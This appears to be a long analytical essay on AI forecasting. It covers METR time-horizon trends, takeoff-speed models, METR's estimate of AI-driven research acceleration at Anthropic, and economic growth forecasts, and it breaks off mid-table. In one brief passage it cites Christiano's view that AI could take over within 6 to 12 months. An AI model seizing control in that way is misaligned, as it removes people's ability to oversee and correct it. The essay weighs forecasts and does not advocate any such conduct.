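Many forecasters knew about the speed-up and expected it to fade. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about 10x a year, up from roughly 3x before 2024, and forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It did so because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep that up once it took a sizeable share of their computing budgets. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown so far, since a doubling time of 3.6 months equals growth of 10x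 a year. The argument for a slowdown is still reasonable and may prove right about 2027.

Todd's forecasts often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. Doing that here gives August 2029 for a work-year, a date that fits neither trend. Someone who can't tell which trend will last is better off keeping both dates and giving each a probability.

A forecaster can also put too much weight on the newest result. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after a model with about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100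 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to the January median. The comparison is rough because the new tasks are harder, and December isn't over, but so far the original forecast looks better than the revised one.

Other trends have broken sharply. One group of researchers tracks time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, they expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

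### Percentages do not rise in a straight line

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which can't keep doubling. The odds of success, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, often grow more steadily. When the odds double at regular intervals, the percentage follows a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top.

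FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale matters. The best score rose from 2% at the end of November 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, or almost three percentage points a month. Another eight months at that pace would have taken it to about 63%. Measured as odds, the score rose from 1:49 to 2:3, doubling every 2.6 months, and another eight months at that rate would have taken it to 85%. Todd reports that the actual score was 94% by September 2026. The odds projection was also too low, but its error was less than a third as large.

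### Tests that run out of hard questions

A benchmark saturates when models succeed at nearly everything in it. METR estimates a model's time horizon from the task length at which successes give way to failures, which is hard to locate when the model fails at very few tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current rate.

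Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. For the January 2026 revision of its task suite, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It called the confidence intervals "still very wide" and reported that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had stated in a paper's title that AI abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

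The measurement for the newest model is the least certain. A forecast that starts from that measurement alone includes all of its error. The slope fitted through many models is more reliable, provided the older models were easier to measure.

### Hours on a test and hours of work

Nguyen and Fithian asked whether each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It roughly does over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on METR's chart. This has little effect on the overall trend. When they estimated AI ability directly, without converting it into human time, it rose almost exactly as METR's horizons do.

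The problem is more serious for extrapolation, because METR's tasks stopped at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship must hold for longer tasks, which could be unusually easy or unusually hard for their length. The work-year dates in the table above depend on the relationship holding at lengths where nobody has tested it. Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. If so, even a perfectly straight line on a chart can't establish that AI itself is improving at a steady rate.

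The time a task takes people also predicts its difficulty for AI better in some fields than in others. It works well for METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relationship for video understanding. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may also be smaller for work without easily checked answers. The acceleration it found on three measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can therefore train models by reinforcement learning.

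Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal research work. At 80% success, Naam's extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes.

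Naam's horizons come from converting scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, not from METR's own measurements. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is probably too high, because METR's November figure for public models was 27 hours at 50% success, and an 80% horizon is always shorter. Naam also lists objections from critics, including that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. This could badly distort the comparison, because if one task in five is impossible at every length, no model can have an 80% horizon.

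If the 33-fold gap is real, its effect on a forecast depends on whether it is growing. A constant gap amounts to about five doublings, which would delay a date by 18 months at the current rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer than METR's, and the delay is greater for more distant targets. A few months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is widening, but this part of Naam's argument would weaken the case for short timelines the most.

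METR has partly conceded the criticism by adding more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These abilities lag, but Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Tests can also understate what AI can do. Cotra points out that by March, when agents' measured horizon was about 12 hours, they had written a browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

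### How long a horizon is long enough?

The formula needs a target, and for most milestones people have to guess it. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At his 4-month doubling time, this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

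Cotra suggests that the target could be much lower because a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, whereas an hour of debugging can't usefully be split among several people. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might act as managers, dividing up projects of any size and keeping careful enough records for others to carry on. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project so cleanly might take two months. Still, at the current rate, agents would reach 50% success on 80-hour tasks in less than six months and on three-work-year tasks in 28 months.

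### Does the trend bend upward?

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, which they call superexponential growth. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time. The horizon then reaches a work-year in about 17 months, instead of 22 with a constant doubling time. It becomes infinite after three years, because the shrinking intervals add up to 36 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the work-year is 29 months away and the horizon never becomes infinite. Lifland and colleagues counted this among the main weaknesses of the time-horizon method, because people disagree strongly about how doubling times will change and small differences lead to vastly different dates.

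An AI that could do everything a person can do would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no length of task at which it started to fail. A trend with a constant doubling time never reaches an infinite horizon, so the doubling time would have to shrink. If long projects break down into short ones, the last few doublings should be easier than the earlier ones. AI that speeds up AI research would be another reason for the doubling time to shrink.

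The doubling time for time horizons fell from about 7 months to about 4, which could be the start of a curve or a single change of pace when companies expanded reinforcement learning. Greenblatt had thought horizons might jump to 8 hours by August 2025, but they did not. A line that steepens once, around 2024, fits the published doubling times about as well as a curve does, so the time-horizon data alone do not yet justify choosing the curve. The two give very different dates for horizons longer than a work-year.

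## Estimating the speed of takeoff

Extending a trend can suggest when AI will be able to do most AI research. How quickly AI improves after that depends on feedback, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. In the best-known version of this idea, I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that the explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because smarter machines could use up all their extra ability just keeping progress at its old pace.

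### What counts as fast

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about Good's idea on a blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from unremarkable to overwhelming in weeks or less, because a program that rewrites itself also gets better at rewriting itself. Hanson replied that growth has nearly always come from many small innovations spread over many groups. He thought machine intelligence might let the whole economy double in months or even weeks, but he doubted that one project would leave everyone else behind.

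Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a test for the speed of takeoff in 2018. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, while the world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years.

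In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a takeoff. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when researchers invent them quickly.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. AI could improve explosively inside a few companies while the economy hardly changed, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. Christiano's test would not detect this until economic output changed. The term "intelligence explosion" also has two current meanings. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean ability that becomes infinite in a finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean only that years of progress happen in months or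 less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In what follows, takeoff is about AI's abilities, and counts as fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years.

### The feedback in one equation

Economists model the feedback with an equation that Charles Jones devised for innovation in general:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

A is the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent λ measures the return to extra effort, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays constant and β is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

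Now suppose AI supplies all the research effort. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β exceeds 1.

If λ = 1.2 and β = 1, then λ − β = 0.2, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15. The next doubling therefore takes 1/1.15, or 0.87, times as long. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5. All the doublings together would take 46 months, at which point A would be infinite. The equation must stop holding before then, but there could be an enormous amount of progress first.

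Progress speeds up if the ratio λ/β is greater than 1, and how sharply it does so depends on the difference λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before.

### Chips, waiting and work that AI cannot do

The table keeps λ = 1.2 and β = 1, starts every case with a six-month doubling and adds one obstacle at a time.

| Case | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
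|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies all the effort | 6 months | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Two of the first six months are waiting time that never shrinks | 6 months | 5.5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Computing power for experiments counts for half of effort and stays fixed | 6 months | 7.9 | 18 | 73 |
| People must do a tenth of the work at today's speed | 6 months | 6.1 | 13 | 288 |

Waiting time is the mildest obstacle. Progress still speeds up, but no doubling can take less than two months. Chan and colleagues say the most important such delay is training runs, which can last three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving a model they have already trained, or by finding ways to train a new one with less computing power.

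Scarce computing power can turn the acceleration into a slowdown, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. In the third case, R grows only as fast as the square root of A, so λ/β would have to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. If experiments and researchers can't replace each other at all, effort grows only as fast as the supply of chips. Progress would then be fast as long as companies kept buying chips rapidly, but AI researchers could not make it any faster.

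Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far researchers can replace computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes. In the other, where experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, adding more of either is nearly useless without more of the other. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments can reveal what works in large AI models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and Chan and colleagues think they could get better at it, but the data don't settle the question. An AI with better judgement about which experiments to run would also get more out of the same chips.

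The last row of the table shows what happens when AI can't do part of the work. If people must do a tenth of it, research can speed up at most tenfold, even if AI does the rest instantly. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually becomes very slow. The row assumes that people's share never shrinks, which is probably too pessimistic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: more research from each unit of computing power, and fewer tasks that only people can do. If the human share halves whenever A doubles, the limit on research speed doubles too, and the acceleration can continue. Chan and colleagues report a model in which automating both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks if it happens fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be the last to be automated or how much they will matter.

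The acceleration can also be real but short. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If this code now gets 50% of the performance the chips allow, AI can at most double that performance. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, and think this is likely to cause growth spurts that end when the remaining problems are ones AI doesn't help with.

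### Estimates of the ratio

Past data can reveal λ/β without revealing either exponent. If software has improved at a steady rate, then in the equation β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of R. The ratio is therefore the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, with both as logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues take threefold yearly growth for each, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. They also list other estimates of software growth, and these imply quite different ratios if effort still triples each year:

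| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5x | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3x | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5x | All stages of training | 1.14 |
| 10x | All stages of training | 2.10 |

The choice of row largely determines the conclusion. Effort is also uncertain, because companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

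Chan and colleagues rely on an analysis by Ho and Whitfill that found central estimates of the ratio from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The equation above also gives 1.5 years for the middle of the range, if software starts by tripling each year and β is 1. It gives about four years at the low end of the range and 11 months at the high end, so people who accept these estimates could still disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

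All of this assumes full automation, which hasn't happened. To study today's partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the figure has risen recently. At 9%, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about half.

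Feedback below the threshold still speeds up software progress. At 9% per point, it has about 0.6 of the strength needed for an explosion. If staff and chips keep growing steadily, feedback of that strength eventually multiplies the pace of software progress by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, and the pace then stays at that level. A company whose pace of progress has doubled may therefore be at the start of an explosion or on its way to a faster but steady pace.

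### Does AI speed researchers up?

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, machine-learning experts 38%, and the programmers 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

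The trial is poor evidence about AI's effect on research today because it tested tools that are now obsolete on people who knew their code extremely well. It is better evidence that self-reports are unreliable, since participants misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x in the terms of the last section.

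METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One of them finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Some people declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. The trial failed partly because programmers had come to rely on AI, so the small uplift it measured is weak evidence that AI was of little use.

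Output figures suggest a larger effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift above 2x for individual researchers. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI did 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with people giving only broad oversight, up from 1% in March. Both are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and neither measures discoveries.

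Discoveries matter most for takeoff, and AI has done worse at them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter that continues Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects that most benchmarks of AI research use narrow tasks with checkable answers. It presents two case studies of open-ended work instead. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results.

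Two papers are a tiny sample, but the results fit the growth-spurt idea, since AI is already very good at research engineering and apparently much weaker at the judgement that open-ended questions need. Such AI could still help a company progress much faster if its researchers had lacked engineering time rather than ideas.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR then estimated how fast a whole company, Anthropic, was improving its models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. In November they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

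Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

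METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic did not pay METR, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions, which is some reason to trust its judgement. But a reader who accepts the 80% is relying on the judgement of a few people who called it substantially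 uncertain.

Anthropic also gave the public a more reassuring message than it gave METR. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubled pace of research that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

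### Three readings of a doubled pace

The AI Futures Project largely accepts METR's central figures. A pace of 1.9 times is a gain of 0.9, and AI accounts for four-fifths of that gain, or about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. They then kept only the runs of their model that reached 1.7x by that date. In half of those runs, a superhuman AI researcher exists by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

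Keeping only the runs that match new evidence is a legitimate way to update a model, but here it leaves only the most explosive few per cent, and the dates depend heavily on the 1.7. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up of 1.3x. That is the top of the range the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, 1.15x to 1.3x, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The lowest of METR's alternatives, 1.1, gives less than 1.1x. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, their dates moved later.

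Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Growth in training compute accounts for part of AI progress and hasn't sped up, so software must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If experiments and labour matter equally for software, the speedup in labour is the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Several months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas, which raises the figure to perhaps 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12x from internal models. Cotra warns that the estimate is very uncertain, but if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

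The 12x figure is weak evidence because METR's programmers badly misjudged their own speed. Cotra's argument also works in reverse. Someone who finds it hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast as they would without AI has a reason to doubt that progress doubled, or that AI caused most of the change.

Christiano's view is similar to the AI Futures Project's. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. In 2018 he argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, meaning that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. A four-year doubling that started now would end in about 2030, so a one-year doubling before then would count as a fast takeoff by his definition. Mowshowitz also takes the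 danger seriously, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

Sceptics have a good alternative explanation for the change at Anthropic, which is that the company may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which use large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and its scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast. Nobody credited AI agents with that, because agents weren't good enough yet. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has sped up about twofold once, so the industry is not moving four times as fast. The delay at Anthropic would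 also explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4. Epoch AI had attributed the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests two other explanations for the high scores of Anthropic's Mythos model. They might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have made an unusually large one-off increase in computing power. Both explanations were reasonable when there was only one model to explain, but they fit METR's evidence less well, because it covers a year of models and METR looked specifically at computing power.

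METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. So the sceptics could be right about how it began even if METR is right about what sustains it now. The public evidence suggests that the speed-up at Anthropic is real, but it can't show how much AI contributed, and it is even weaker on whether the speed-up will grow.

### What to watch for in 2027

The most useful observation will be whether progress speeds up a second time without a matching jump in training compute. If reasoning training caused a one-time speedup, Anthropic's pace should stay near 1.9 times its old rate. The pace could also level off if feedback is below the threshold. The AI Futures Project and Christiano expect the pace to keep rising.

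The change would have to be large, because the index is noisy. If METR repeated its analysis in late 2027 and found four times the old rate, with the same proportional uncertainty, the interval would run from about 3.2 to 5.9 times, well above today's interval. If it found 2.5 times the old rate, the interval would run from 2.0 to 3.7, and both sides could cite the result as evidence.

OpenAI's pace is a better test than Anthropic's. OpenAI's models had their speed-up from reasoning in 2024, so a second doubling could not be that same speed-up arriving late. If OpenAI's pace doubles again while its computing power grows as before, nostalgebraist's explanation will be much harder to defend. If both companies' rates stay flat through 2027, the forecast of an explosion that year will have failed, unless a government or the companies themselves deliberately slowed development.

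Neither result would settle the objection that AI is only getting better at tasks with checkable answers. Settling it would require repeating the open-ended studies with many more than two papers. If the original authors accept the agents' answers, AI will have become good at the part of research where it now looks weakest. If agents still fail these tests while benchmark scores rise quickly, the takeoff may be real but limited to tasks with checkable answers.

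## From AI capability to jobs and growth

Rapid progress inside AI companies changes the wider economy only if other firms use the AI. An economic forecast must therefore estimate what AI can do, how much of it firms adopt, how far their costs fall, and how much the remaining human work limits output. These estimates are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If each of the four could be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the final figure will typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If all four errors point the same way, it will be wrong by a factor of sixteen.

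### Acemoglu's four inputs

The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small cost saving in some tasks raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving times those tasks' share of GDP. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation is

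exposed tasks × share worth automating × labour cost saving × labour share

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

That is a gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Exposed tasks, which a language model could make much faster, account for about 20% of GDP. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how often firms would save money by automating a task at current prices. The 27% is an average from experiments with customer-service staff and professional writers. The last input, 57%, is the share of these tasks' cost that goes to wages, and it is needed because AI saves only on wages. Acemoglu thinks even 0.71% may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. When he allows for harder tasks, his estimate falls below 0.53%.

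### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a result almost ten times as large.

| Input changed | Exposed tasks | Worth automating | Cost saving | Points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Acemoglu) | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 |
| Exposed tasks | 60% | 23% | 27% | 0.21 |
| Worth automating | 20% | 50% | 27% | 0.15 |
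| Cost saving | 20% | 23% | 40% | 0.10 |
| All three (Aghion and Bunel) | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 |

The change in exposed tasks matters most and has the weakest support. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require, whereas Acemoglu's source rated tasks. The 60% is also a share of tasks, not of GDP. The 50% is easier to defend, because Acemoglu's 23% is based on AI being no cheaper in ten years than it is now, while Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year. They get the 40% by including an experiment in which programmers became 56% more productive, which Acemoglu left out because its task was so narrow. With the lowest and highest values Aghion and Bunel consider reasonable, the formula gives 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

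*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by 20% over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's figure. In its experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 models or without AI. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute, and each year of model progress cut the time for a task by another 8%. The 20% estimate extends this trend to the middle of the decade, which gives a productivity boost of 175%, and assumes that automating every exposed task will be profitable.

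But Merali treats the 175% productivity gain as a cost saving, and no firm can save more than 100% of a cost. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 64% less time for a task. With 64%, the formula gives about 7% over ten years, or somewhat more if firms do more of the tasks that have become cheaper. If only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating, it gives 1.7%. Treating a productivity gain as a cost saving makes little difference at Acemoglu's 27%, because a worker who is 27% more productive needs 21% less time.

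Other estimates fall between these. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) models 65 American industries separately and finds a gain of up to 0.9 points a year. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic got 0.7 to 1.8 points by applying Acemoglu's framework to records of how people use Claude. People choose when to use Claude, so those records probably overrepresent the tasks it does well, and the savings on other exposed tasks may be smaller.

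### The case for explosive growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts. In twelve, AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth. The other two come from models in which growth reaches 18% and 30% a year. At 18%, an economy is about five times as large after ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts that figure with Acemoglu's 0.71% and attributes the gap to disagreement on three questions, the first of which is which jobs AI can automate.

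Acemoglu's formula can't produce explosive growth with any inputs. Even if AI did every task and firms paid no wages, the formula would give a one-off gain of 57%. Forecasts of explosive growth rely on feedback, and the simplest kind comes from investment. In today's economy, extra machines add less and less output unless there are more people to run them. Machines that could do all human work would remove that limit. Suppose a dollar's worth of such machines produces 60 cents of goods a year, their owners reinvest half of that, and 10 cents' worth of machines wears out. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year, and output grows with it for as long as there is enough energy and material.

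Research by AI adds a second kind of feedback. If AI also invents better machines, as in the takeoff model but across the whole economy, the growth rate itself can keep rising. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* says the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper is that it omits channels like this. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound.

The savings from automation can also grow over time. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. Savings come later because machines have historically improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people. At that rate, a machine that costs the same as a worker today will do the task for nearly 40% less than a worker in ten years.

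The 18% comes from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. Everyone still has a job in this model, but wages fall by about 85% because machines compete with people for every task. The 30% comes from GATE, a model by Epoch AI, which reaches that growth rate by 2035 on its default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect such growth in the United States within ten years. GATE also implies that the best level of investment in AI in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $450 billion on capital that year. If the model were right, investors would be making an enormous mistake, so its default settings probably leave out something important.

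Both models show what would follow if AI could do all or nearly all work, a possibility many economists have not seriously considered. Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally* to working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people do. Cunningham now thinks this might happen, and that things would "go bananas" if it did.

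### What the remaining human work limits

The main argument against expecting explosive growth is that the tasks AI can't do limit output, just as they can limit the speed of AI research. If the economy needs every kind of task in fixed proportions and people move to the remaining tasks, output can double when AI does half the tasks and rise tenfold when it does 90%.

Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but growth can still be very fast before output reaches that limit. If output doubles over thirty years, it grows by 2.3% a year, and if it rises tenfold, it grows by 8% a year. Over ten years, the same increases require growth of 7% and 26% a year. Bottlenecks therefore rule out explosive growth only if people keep a large share of the work, or if AI takes over their work slowly.

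When Karger and colleagues asked economists to explain their growth forecasts, the economists most often cited slow adoption. Electricity is the standard example. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with rows of similar machines along one central shaft. Productivity rose only in the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention, when small motors let each machine run separately and let owners arrange them in an assembly line. The economists also cited the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, shortages of chips, ageing populations and trade wars. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

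Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that growth will explode by 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will by 2050, especially if AI can do much of the reorganising that took factory owners thirty years. The lack of a precedent for such growth is not strong evidence against it, because no past economy had machines that could replace most workers.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

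Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The 121 economists and AI specialists in the final sample were about one in forty of the nearly 4,900 experts invited, and only two of the economists came from the group invited for being well known.

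The participants gave probabilities for three scenarios, which describe what AI will be able to do as cheaply and reliably as people by the end of 2030, whether or not firms have adopted it.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
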